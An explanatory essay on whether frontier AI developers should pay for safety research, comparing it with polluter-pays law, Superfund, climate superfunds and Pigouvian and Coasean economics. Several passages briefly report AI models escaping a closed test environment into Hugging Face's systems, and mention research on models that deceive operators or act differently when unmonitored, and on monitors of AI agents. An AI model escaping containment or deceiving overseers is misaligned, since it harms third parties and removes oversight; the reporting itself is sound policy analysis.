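# Should AI developers pay for safety research the way polluters pay for cleanup?

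## What developers spend on safety research now, and who else pays for it

Environmental law in many countries makes companies that pollute pay for the damage. It often also makes companies that sell batteries, tyres or packaging deal with those products after customers throw them away. A handful of companies now build AI models that they say could do serious harm. Should the law, by the same reasoning, make them contribute to AI safety research?

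A legislature could charge the companies and pass the money to universities, government institutes or independent laboratories, or it could order the companies to do the research themselves. The choice affects who picks the research questions and who sees the answers. A university group paid from a public fund can publish an unflattering finding about a model, but it may not have full access to the model. The company's own staff have that access, but their employer may prefer to keep the finding quiet.

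Either duty would add to what companies, governments and charities already spend on safety research. That amount is hard to estimate, partly because people use the word "safety" for several different activities.

### Smoke, filters and paperwork

When a factory burns coal to make bricks, the owner pays for clay, coal and wages, and the builder pays for the bricks. The family downwind breathes the smoke and washes soot off the windows. The price of a brick doesn't include those costs, so the factory burns more coal than it would if the owner had to cover them. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. The owner would create a benefit of this kind by designing a cleaner kiln and publishing the plans, because every other brickworks could use them for free. Safety research is somewhat like the kiln, since a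 published method for detecting when a model's output is deceptive also helps the publisher's competitors.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify these developers by the computing power ("compute") used in training and by revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

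Capability research is meant to make models more powerful, for example through better training methods or better data. Safety research is meant to find out how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it, for example by testing whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring it. A lot of research serves both purposes. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

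Running safeguards on a finished system is different from either kind of research. In the brickworks example, it would be keeping the chimney filter running, whereas research would mean working out how to build a better one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. This work costs money and may prevent harm, but most of it teaches nobody anything new about how models go wrong. The flagged transcripts could still be good material for research on that question.

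Companies also spend on compliance, meaning the policies and reports they write for regulators or to keep their own promises. Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023 and updated in February 2026. Maintaining such a policy takes staff time, which a company could easily book under "safety" even though the work is not research.

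### What the companies report

The most informative company figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research.

Anthropic produced this number to help monitor AI development, not to show how much it cares about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the leading developers to coordinate on slowing down, which would require some way of checking what each company was doing. Anthropic looked at compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

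The 6% depends a good deal on how Anthropic sorted the work. It is a share of the compute used for AI research and development, which excludes the large amount used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Within research and development, it counted work as safety research only if the work did not also advance capabilities. The company therefore calls its estimate conservative, which seems fair. A looser rule for work that served both purposes would have given a higher figure for the same week's work.

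Some outside researchers would draw the line in much the same place. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The paper illustrates its scheme with invented figures for a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and development, 4% on other research and development, and 4% on safeguard classifiers. Counting the classifiers as non-capabilities research would double that category's apparent share of compute, from 4% to 8%.

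Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs much less of it than frontier training does. A researcher can spend a year studying the internals of an existing model and use a trivial number of chip-hours. Salaries might be a better measure, but outsiders cannot calculate them for Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI divides the company's spending into compute for research and development, other compute, and everything else, and it cannot separate out staff costs.

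One week is also a short sample, and a big training run or a burst of safety experiments during it would skew the safety share. Still, the July figure suggests that safety research took a single-digit share of Anthropic's research compute, on a strict definition, in mid-2026. It doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic describes the measurements as a prototype and says that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent checks. It plans to embed outside evaluators who could verify such figures.

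Press accounts agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what a further figure of 12% measures. According to IT之家, safety research takes about 12% of the compute used for research and development carried out by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's AI agents devote a larger share of their compute to safety than the company as a whole does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12% as the share of all research and development compute that goes to AI-driven work, whether or not that work is related to safety.

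In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, which is a guess, and if the July week was typical, safety research's 6% share was roughly $300 million of compute in the quarter. Even if all the spending went to research and development, that share would be no more than $600 million. Salaries would be additional.

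In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever the system covers, and that it would not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

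This 20% is overhead on the monitored work, and OpenAI did not say that a fifth of all its compute goes to safety. The overhead also goes to monitoring models, which is a safeguard rather than research. Comparing it with Anthropic's 6% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety research. The two-week pause is harder to classify, because OpenAI used it both to harden its research systems and to have people attack them in search of weaknesses, and those attacks do produce some knowledge.

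Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem not to have published anything comparable. Companies are generally disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even basic facts, such as the size of the training data, for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can instead look at the research that companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. This method can detect a shift in what a company chooses to talk about, but it is a weak guide to spending. A company may publish its safety work precisely because it keeps its capability work secret, and a blog post that took a week counts as much as a project that took a year.

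Better figures would probably require regular reporting. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies periodically disclose how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors check these disclosures. The aim is again to slow AI development, but anyone who wanted to charge developers for neglecting safety research would need the same figures.

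### Governments, foundations and industry funds

Outside the companies, the sums are mostly smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded body of its kind, has described its budget as £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. That pays for testing companies' models and advising ministers as well as for research. Its American counterpart started with much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. If the rough estimate above is close, Anthropic spent more on compute alone for safety research in one quarter than the British institute's entire annual budget.

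Some of the public money funds grants. The Alignment Project, a fund that the British institute runs for research on keeping AI systems under control, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. In this case a frontier developer is paying for safety research by others, but it does so voluntarily and chose the amount itself.

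The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund that October with a little over $10 million for independent researchers. Several philanthropists contributed part of the money. The total is very small for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

Philanthropists were paying for safety research before most governments took an interest in it. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

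The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made a much larger commitment. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get. Resilience could include a good deal of safety research, but also a good deal of ordinary cybersecurity. The foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so this charitable money comes from frontier AI development. No law requires the foundation to spend any particular share of it on safety research.

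### Two targets from 2023

In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, a group of researchers called on AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported that three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the call, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The group also wanted companies to be legally liable for harms from their frontier systems that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

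The journal *Science* published a revised version of the paper in May 2024, which kept the one-third recommendation. No frontier developer is known to have adopted the target, although some bills would make a minimum share a legal requirement. Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with that target, because it is a share of compute. The recommendation applies to budgets, which include salaries, and it covers "ethical use" as well, which is broader than safety research as defined here. Suppose that a company spends 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on people, and that safety research uses 6% of the compute and a third of the people. Safety research would then take up about 11.5% of the budget, which is nearly double the 6% figure but, even on these fairly generous assumptions, only about a third of the target.

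OpenAI had made its own promise that July. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the problem over four years. The promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023, so its share of OpenAI's total shrank as the company bought more chips, though many people remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the company's compute in 2023 would be under 1% of its compute three years later.

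The team did not last long enough for this to matter. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Nobody outside the company could enforce the 20% commitment, and *Fortune* reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

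## What the polluter-pays principle makes polluters pay for

Polluters have had less freedom over what they pay than OpenAI had over its promise of compute. Over the past fifty years, governments have used the polluter-pays principle to make companies pay more and more of the cost of their pollution, first for filters, then for poisoned soil and ruined wells. Research doesn't fit neatly among these costs, because governments that made polluters buy filters were often willing to fund research into better ones.

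### From filters to damages

The principle began as a rule about trade. Around 1970 many rich countries were tightening environmental standards, and each had reason to fear that its neighbours would subsidise their industries through the change. If the French government bought filters for its steelworks while German steelworks paid for their own, French steel would be cheaper even if it was made no more efficiently. The members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on a common rule in *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972). Under this rule, the polluter should bear the cost of the measures that public authorities require "to ensure that the environment is in an acceptable state", and governments should not subsidise those measures in ways that seriously distort trade.

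The OECD pointed out thirty years later, in *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), that a polluter does not necessarily pay anything to anyone under this rule. A steelworks that buys its own filter has complied. On a narrow reading, it also owes nothing for the smoke that gets past the filter, as long as the smoke stays within the legal limit.

Later texts extended the principle to more costs. It entered European treaty law with the Single European Act of 1987, according to Tobey and Smets in *The Polluter-Pays Principle in the Context of Agriculture and the Environment*. In 1989 the OECD applied it to accidental pollution, treating the plant's operator as the polluter. Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, went well beyond prevention, since "the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution".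 But governments have plenty of ways to avoid applying it, because they need only "endeavour" to promote this approach, with due regard to the public interest and without distorting trade.

Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases EU environmental policy on several principles, including that the polluter should pay. It does not define who counts as a polluter or what they must pay. A 2004 directive adds some detail by requiring the operators of certain risky activities to prevent or repair damage to water, land and protected wildlife.

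National laws differ on how much the principle covers. A French law of 1995 limited it to the cost of preventing, reducing and controlling pollution, while a Belgian law of 1999 on the marine environment added the cost of repairing the damage. As of 2002, the OECD knew of no binding international instrument that gave this broader version a clear and precise basis. The OECD withdrew its 1972 text in November 2023. By then, the principle had long been part of treaties and national laws.

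Lawmakers also have some choice over who counts as the polluter. In 1975 the European Commission included anyone who "creates conditions leading to" environmental damage, and recommended placing the cost where this would work best administratively and economically. For waste, that may be the company that made the product rather than the person who threw it away, as in extended producer responsibility. This gives legislatures a precedent for charging the developer of an AI model rather than the customer who misused it.

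### A leaking tank

Suppose a metal-plating works stores solvent in an old tank, and the solvent leaks into the groundwater. A better tank would have prevented the leak. Now someone has to pump out the water and treat it, which costs far more than a better tank would have. The neighbours want compensation for their wells. Before anyone can start pumping, an engineer must find out how far the solvent has spread by drilling test wells, estimate the danger to people who drink the water, and compare ways of removing the solvent.

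A polluter could face bills for prevention, cleanup, compensation and study. The 1972 version of the principle covered prevention. Broader versions add cleanup and compensation, although in practice polluters pay compensation mainly under ordinary liability law.

The principle is less clear about who should pay for study. Some versions charge polluters for the government's costs of measurement, surveillance and inspection, but research into new methods is treated differently. In 1974 the OECD recommended that governments strictly limit their aid to polluters, but decided that aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology was "not necessarily incompatible" with the principle. Governments used this exception to support work including electric vehicles, renewable energy and removing sulphur from smoke, though the sums were generally small. The exception makes economic sense because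 a new method, like the cleaner kiln, also benefits companies that did not pay for it.

In its original form, the polluter-pays principle allows taxpayers to fund research but doesn't require them to, so it is hard to derive a duty to fund research directly from the principle. The OECD has also accepted "redistributive" charges, in which polluters pay into a fund that later subsidises pollution control. A levy on AI developers to fund safety research would resemble these charges more than a cleanup bill.

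### Superfund

The best-known law that makes polluters pay for cleanup is the US Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA. Most people call it Superfund, after the trust fund it created. Congress passed it in 1980, two years after New York State declared a health emergency at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there in the 1940s and early 1950s, and a school and houses later went up at the site.

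The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first assesses how dangerous a site is and puts the worst sites on a national list. It then looks for the companies and people who may have to pay, including the site's present owner and whoever owned or ran it when the waste went in. A factory that arranged for someone to dispose of its waste there is also liable, as is a haulier that chose the site.

Liability under the US Superfund law is strict, so the EPA doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste that a company dumped before 1980, often legally. Where nobody can divide the harm among the liable parties, liability is joint and several, which means the EPA can demand the whole bill from any one of them. The statute doesn't contain the words "joint and several", but judges have read the rule into it since the early 1980s.

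Suppose a dump that took waste from three companies needs a $40 million cleanup. One company sent a tenth of the waste and is still in business, while the other two have dissolved. Under several liability, the surviving company would owe $4 million. Under joint and several liability, it could owe all $40 million, and its right to sue the other two for their shares would be worthless. In 2009 the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for a company to avoid joint and several liability by showing a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

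The EPA usually tries to get the companies to agree to do the work. If they refuse, it can order them to, and a company that defies the order without good reason risks daily fines and damages of up to three times what the government spends. The agency can also clean up the site itself with money from the trust fund and sue the companies for its costs. Most companies would rather hire their own contractors than pay for the government's, so the threat works fairly well. Responsible parties have carried out or paid for roughly 70% of the long-term cleanups.

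The orphan share is the part of the cleanup bill whose responsible party is unknown, insolvent or gone. When every party has disappeared, the trust fund pays, and the state normally contributes 10% of the construction cost. When a solvent company remains, the EPA can make it cover the missing parties' share too. Since 1996 the agency has often forgiven part of its own costs in settlements to reduce that burden.

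Congress originally financed the trust fund mainly through taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals, and in 1986 it added a tax on corporate income. A chemical company therefore paid even if none of its waste had leaked. All of these taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund was depleted by 2003, and ordinary taxpayers then paid most of the cost of cleaning up the orphan sites. Congress later reinstated the chemical taxes, starting in July 2022, and the oil tax, starting in January 2023.

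The European Community challenged the original taxes under the world trade rules of the time, arguing that imported chemicals caused no pollution in the United States and that only American producers benefited from the cleanup. According to the OECD, the panel that heard the case in 1987 found that those rules allowed, but did not require, a country to follow the polluter-pays principle when taxing imports.

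Superfund has also led to large legal costs. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), by Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went to transaction costs, mostly legal disputes, rather than cleanup. For very large industrial firms, the figure was 21%. A RAND study of 18 sites the following year found that transaction costs made up 32% of the responsible parties' spending, and that the burden was much heavier on small firms.

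Much of the insurers' figure came from disputes over whether old insurance policies covered this kind of pollution at all, so the 21% is probably a better guide to what a large company would face. At that rate, about four-fifths of the money went to the sites. Many cleanups were also at an early stage, when lawyers were busy and the expensive construction had not begun. Still, a fifth or a third of the money is a lot to lose. The main cause was that the law made companies argue about who had put what in the ground decades earlier. A tax per barrel of oil avoids that argument, but it charges careful and careless companies alike.

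### Letting the polluter do the study

Cleanup law comes closest to imposing a duty to do research when it requires a remedial investigation and feasibility study before the EPA chooses how to clean up a Superfund site. The investigation establishes what is in the ground, where it is moving and whom it could harm. The feasibility study compares possible remedies, including their cost, and may involve testing a treatment on samples from the site. The responsible parties often do this work or pay for it.

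The law partly guards against companies that would prefer to find nothing wrong. The EPA may let a company do the study only if the company is qualified, someone competent helps the agency oversee the work, and the company reimburses the cost of that oversight. The EPA also picks the remedy itself. Even so, it has not always trusted companies to assess the health risks. It stopped letting them write that part of the study in 1990, then allowed it again under supervision in 1996.

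Portland Harbor, a polluted stretch of river in Oregon, shows what such a duty can achieve and how it can go wrong. In 2001, a group of companies and local public bodies agreed to carry out the study. They spent more than $100 million on it, which few governments would have spent on studying a single harbour. The companies had the money and the data, but they also had a strong interest in finding that a cheap remedy would do. The EPA found fault with the group's comparison of possible remedies and rewrote it, and did not choose a remedy until 2017.

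These studies are much narrower than most AI safety research. They examine a known hazard at one place and end when the agency has enough information to choose a remedy. General knowledge about toxic chemicals has to come from elsewhere. When Congress amended the law in 1986, it created a university research programme on hazardous substances and authorised money for it from the trust fund. It also said that manufacturers, or the parties responsible for a site, should pay for research to fill gaps in knowledge of a chemical's health effects. This is closer to what a duty on AI developers would involve, but Congress worded it as a "sense of the Congress", which is not binding. The oil company BP paid for broad research by outside scientists after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but through a fund it had voluntarily pledged.

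### Principles without statutes

The principle may achieve little without a law to carry it out, as Florida shows. Farms south of Lake Okeechobee, most of which grow sugar cane, release phosphorus that flows into the Everglades and upsets the wetland's plant life. In 1996 nearly 70% of the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment that made polluters in the farming area "primarily responsible" for the cost of dealing with their pollution. On the same day they rejected a penny-a-pound fee on sugar, which would have raised money directly.

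The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the amendment had no effect until the legislature passed a law to implement it, because it did not settle how to work out each polluter's share or who would collect it. The state's attorney general had argued that the amendment created an obligation on its own. The legislature never passed such a law. According to a study commissioned by the Everglades Foundation, agriculture causes 76% of the phosphorus pollution and pays 24% of the cost of dealing with it. The foundation campaigns for restoration and has an interest in showing a large gap, but its figures would have to be badly wrong for farms to be paying most of the cost.

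In the EU, the polluter-pays principle has treaty status and is backed by a good deal of legislation, but public money still pays for a lot of cleanup. The European Court of Auditors' *The Polluter Pays Principle* (2021) found that the principle's coverage was incomplete and varied between policy areas. According to Claims Journal (2021), the auditors looked at 42 cleanup projects that had received €180 million of EU money. About a third of that money went to orphan pollution, where nobody could identify a polluter or make one pay. Using public money this way is hard to avoid at old sites, but the auditors also found projects where it was used because national authorities had failed to enforce the law, which is less excusable.

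Some of these gaps come from insolvency. A mine or chemical plant may cause more damage than its owner can pay for, so a government can require insurance or a bank guarantee before work starts. EU law doesn't require such guarantees everywhere, so taxpayers pay when the polluter is bankrupt (EU Reporter, 2021). Farm pollution raises a different problem because it comes from thousands of fields and is hard to trace to any one of them.

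The auditors also found that most member states charge industrial polluters nothing for emissions below the permitted limit, according to Lawyer Monthly's *September 2021 Edition* (2021). Those emissions still have a high cost to society. The finding bears on an old complaint that the principle amounts to a licence to pollute. The philosopher Michael Sandel made this case in a 1997 *New York Times* article against trading emission permits. He argued that a fine marks pollution as wrong, whereas a fee makes it one more business expense.

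There is some evidence that payment can change behaviour in this way. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were now paying for the extra time. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

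The OECD answers that paying does not authorise anyone to pollute. Polluters must keep within the limits that the authorities set and bear the cost of doing so. This is a good answer where the limits are strict, but where they are loose, most European factories already have a better deal than Sandel's fee, since they may emit up to the limit for free. The Haifa fine was also very small, and a larger charge would probably work differently. A levy on AI developers would invite the same complaint if it replaced safety rules, because a company might reasonably conclude that it had paid for its risks and could go on taking them.

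### Charging for old emissions

Vermont and New York have tried to extend the Superfund idea from poisoned land to the climate. Vermont passed the first "climate superfund" law in 2024, after catastrophic floods the previous summer (Insurance Journal, *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit*, 2026). The law makes large fossil fuel companies pay a share of the state's costs of adapting to climate change, in proportion to what they produced and refined between 1995 and 2024.

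New York followed that December with a law seeking a much larger sum, $75 billion over 25 years, for flood protection, better drainage and similar projects. It covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions worldwide between 2000 and 2024, and requires no finding of fault, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026). The law for toxic sites also imposes liability retroactively and without fault, but under New York's law each company owes only its proportional share. A company with 4% of the covered emissions would owe $3 billion, and the state could not make it pay a bankrupt competitor's share.

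New York has not been able to collect the money. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes, of the federal court for the Northern District of New York, struck the law down. She held that federal law, in particular the Clean Air Act, bars the state from imposing liability for emissions beyond its borders. She also held that making foreign producers pay would intrude on foreign affairs, which belong to the federal government. The EPA had by then rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, but the judge held that this did not free the state to act, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026) reports that a second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, also ruled against the law on 23 September.

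The state argues that it is raising money to deal with harm inside New York, not regulating pollution around the world, and it is appealing both decisions. The main hearing on Vermont's law was in March 2026, but there was still no ruling in early September. *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (Winters, 2026) reports that lawmakers in several other states said they still wanted laws of their own.

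All of these laws may depend on a different case, in which Boulder County, Colorado, is suing the oil company Suncor. On 5 October the Supreme Court heard arguments on whether local governments can sue oil and gas companies over the costs of climate change, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026) reported. A decision may not come until spring 2027, and a broad win for Suncor could end every state's attempt to charge for climate damage.

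So far the courts have ruled against New York because of limits on a state's power, not because they found it unfair to charge for past emissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is challenging Vermont's law, does make the fairness argument, objecting to "retroactive penalties on energy companies for lawful emissions". An oil company that ran permitted refineries and met demand for petrol in 1998 could not have known that Vermont would charge it for the emissions a quarter of a century later. The charge raises money, but it can't reduce those past emissions.

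Defenders can reply that the toxic-waste law is retroactive too, and that courts have upheld it for decades. They can also point out that the damage is happening now, and that if the companies don't pay for it, Vermont's taxpayers will have to, even though they had even less control over how much oil the companies sold. The 1995 start date also helps the defenders' case. By then the United Nations had published its first major scientific assessment of climate change and governments had signed a treaty on it, so the companies could hardly claim ignorance.

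These replies are decent, but the comparison with toxic waste has limits. A leaking dump is in one place and contains particular companies' drums, whereas Vermont's floods came from an atmosphere the whole world has changed. American courts also reject some retroactive charges. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make a company that had left coal mining in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care.

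A levy on AI developers would avoid most of this trouble if a legislature set it in advance and based it on each year's revenue or training compute. Developers would know the price before they trained the next model and could change their plans. A charge for models already released would face the same objection as Vermont's.

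## The argument for charging developers, premise by premise

A levy set in advance would escape the complaint about Vermont's law, but a legislature would still need a reason to charge developers rather than taxpayers. The comparison with polluters offers one, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier development imposes risks on people who did not agree to them and who get nothing for bearing them.
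2. Whoever imposes such a risk should bear its cost.
3. Safety research stands to AI risk as cleanup or abatement (reducing pollution at its source) stands to pollution.
4. So frontier developers should bear the cost of safety research.

Economists and philosophers were arguing about the second step long before anyone applied it to AI. The third is newer and harder to defend.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

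Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. Neither the hospital nor the patients whose operations it has to cancel bought the model, agreed to the risk, or got a discount for bearing it. Hugging Face was in much the same position when OpenAI's models got into its systems.

In *AI's Tax on Society*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) lists many other costs that AI companies leave to the public, including higher electricity bills, depleted water supplies, the unpaid use of personal data and creative work, and the hours that teachers and journal editors spend on AI-written submissions. Some of these are easier to document than the risk of a catastrophe. But safety research, such as testing whether a model deceives its operators, wouldn't reduce most of them, so they support other charges, such as a price for water or training data.

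Solove also counts the workers and artists whose livelihoods AI undermines. A century ago, in *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou argued against counting such losses. When a railway takes business from a canal, the canal's owners lose money, but by Pigou's reasoning their former customers gain as much from the lower prices. A government may still want to help a displaced illustrator, but the illustrator's loss isn't an externality in the way soot is. The case for funding safety research has to rest on harms the research could reduce, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or systems that escape their developers' control.

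AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. A patient may recover because a chemist used a model to find a drug, and other companies learn from what a developer publishes. If outsiders gain more than they lose, a developer could argue that the public owes it money.

The usual reply is to treat the benefit and the harm separately. A hospital does a lot of good but still has to put a filter on its incinerator, because it can cut the smoke without treating fewer patients. A developer may likewise be able to make a model less useful to burglars without making it less useful to chemists. Where others benefit from a model without paying the developer, a government can subsidise that benefit. The people harmed are also not always the ones who benefit, since a hospital that is burgled may not have received any of the drugs the chemists developed. The objection is stronger where safety and usefulness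 are hard to separate, or where a charge would slow down development as a whole.

Developers can also say that they already lose money on unsafe products, since customers leave and investors become wary. This is true of some harms but not others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that sells to many households. A household will pay less for an AI model that it expects to harm its own members, so the developer has a reason to care about that harm. The household also suffers from its neighbours' use of the model, through fraud or political manipulation for example, but it can't avoid this by refusing to buy, so this harm doesn't affect the price.

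In the model, the developer suffers no more from this outside harm than a single household does, and in one version it doesn't suffer at all. In a country of 100 million households, it would therefore take account of about one part in 100 million of the harm. Real developers are more exposed, because a scandal can bring lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. But users may overlook even harm to themselves, such as the gradual loss of skills from relying on a chatbot, in which case the price doesn't protect them from it.

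Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with its Claude Mythos model, giving it only to a restricted group under the name Project Glasswing. This is good evidence that developers sometimes act on risks to outsiders, as the model predicts. The developer in the model tests risky systems even when no law requires it, but it tests them on more people than would be best for society and releases some systems that society would be better off without.

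### Taxing the smoke

Pigou studied cases where the return to a business differs from the return to society, as with factory smoke. He suggested taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing those that help them.

Economists now call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, and in the textbook version it equals the marginal external cost, which is the harm to outsiders from one more unit. Suppose the soot from every extra thousand bricks does $40 of damage to the neighbours' washing and windows. With a tax of $40 per thousand, the owner of the brickworks makes another thousand only if builders will pay enough to cover the damage as well as the coal. If a filter would stop the soot for $25 per thousand bricks, the owner buys it because it costs less than the tax.

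The tax works by changing what the brickworks does, wherever the money goes. Pigou's argument therefore only partly supports a levy that takes the same share of every developer's revenue. Such a levy would discourage frontier development in general, but it would give no developer a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that other economists were too quick to make a polluting factory pay. Smoke does damage only because people live nearby, and protecting them harms the factory. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," he wrote (quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

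In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs $3 more to keep. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer the rancher up to $3 not to keep the steer, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it brings in enough to cover the $3 as well as its other costs. As long as bargaining is free, the law affects who ends up richer but not how many cattle there are.

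Bargaining is rarely free, as Coase knew, and its cost affects which rule works best. David Friedman's *Implications of Coase for Law* gives the example of airport noise. The airport could reduce the noise, residents could soundproof their houses, or landowners could use the land for wheat instead of housing. A tax on noise is wasteful if soundproofing is cheaper than making planes quieter. Similarly, if hospitals can repair their software for less than developers would spend building models that refuse to attack it, charging developers for every break-in could push them into precautions that cost more than the repairs.

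Coase's argument leaves open whether developers should pay. It shows that, on grounds of efficiency, causing harm is not enough of a reason to charge them, and that someone has to compare what each side could do about the harm. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) offered lawyers a way to make that comparison. It argues that in cases such as accidents and pollution, the cost should go to whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, if nobody knows who that is, to whoever can most easily make deals to correct a wrong assignment.

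Developers do fairly well on both tests. A developer can examine a model before anyone else uses it, change its training and restrict who gets access. There are few developers, and each has contracts with its customers, so it can pass on a cost or insist on precautions. Bystanders have no such contracts, and a bystander such as a hospital doesn't know which model a future attacker will use. Coase himself thought direct regulation might be better when smoke affects a vast number of people.

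Still, others can prevent some AI harms at lower cost than the developer can. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers' orders, and a bank can phone a client before it sends a large payment. Developers have the clearest advantage with risks that come from how a model was trained, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, because only they can retrain the model unless they publish its parameters. Whether the law should instead charge chip makers or cloud companies is a separate question.

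Efficiency also doesn't settle who should pay. As Calabresi and Melamed point out, a society can let people do something for free and then pay them to do less of it, or it can make them buy the right to do it. A government could likewise pay developers to do safety research or make them do it at their own expense. Both policies might produce the same research, but the first would leave developers richer at the public's expense.

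### Who should pay for a shared problem

Philosophers have spent decades on a similar question about climate change and, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, have largely converged on three principles. Under the polluter-pays principle, which some call "contributor pays", people pay in proportion to how much they contributed to the problem. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the harmful activity pay, even if they did not carry it out. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth.

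Henry Shue, one of the first philosophers to write about climate justice, compares the contributor's duty to what parents expect of small children, who are told to tidy up after themselves. He also sees the charge as a way to correct an unfair advantage. A company that keeps the profit from an activity and leaves others with the risk has gained at their expense, and making it pay partly restores the balance.

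Paying by contribution is awkward for climate change because many emitters are dead, and many didn't know they were doing harm. These problems don't apply to today's frontier AI developers, because the companies still exist and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned that AI could lead to a catastrophe.

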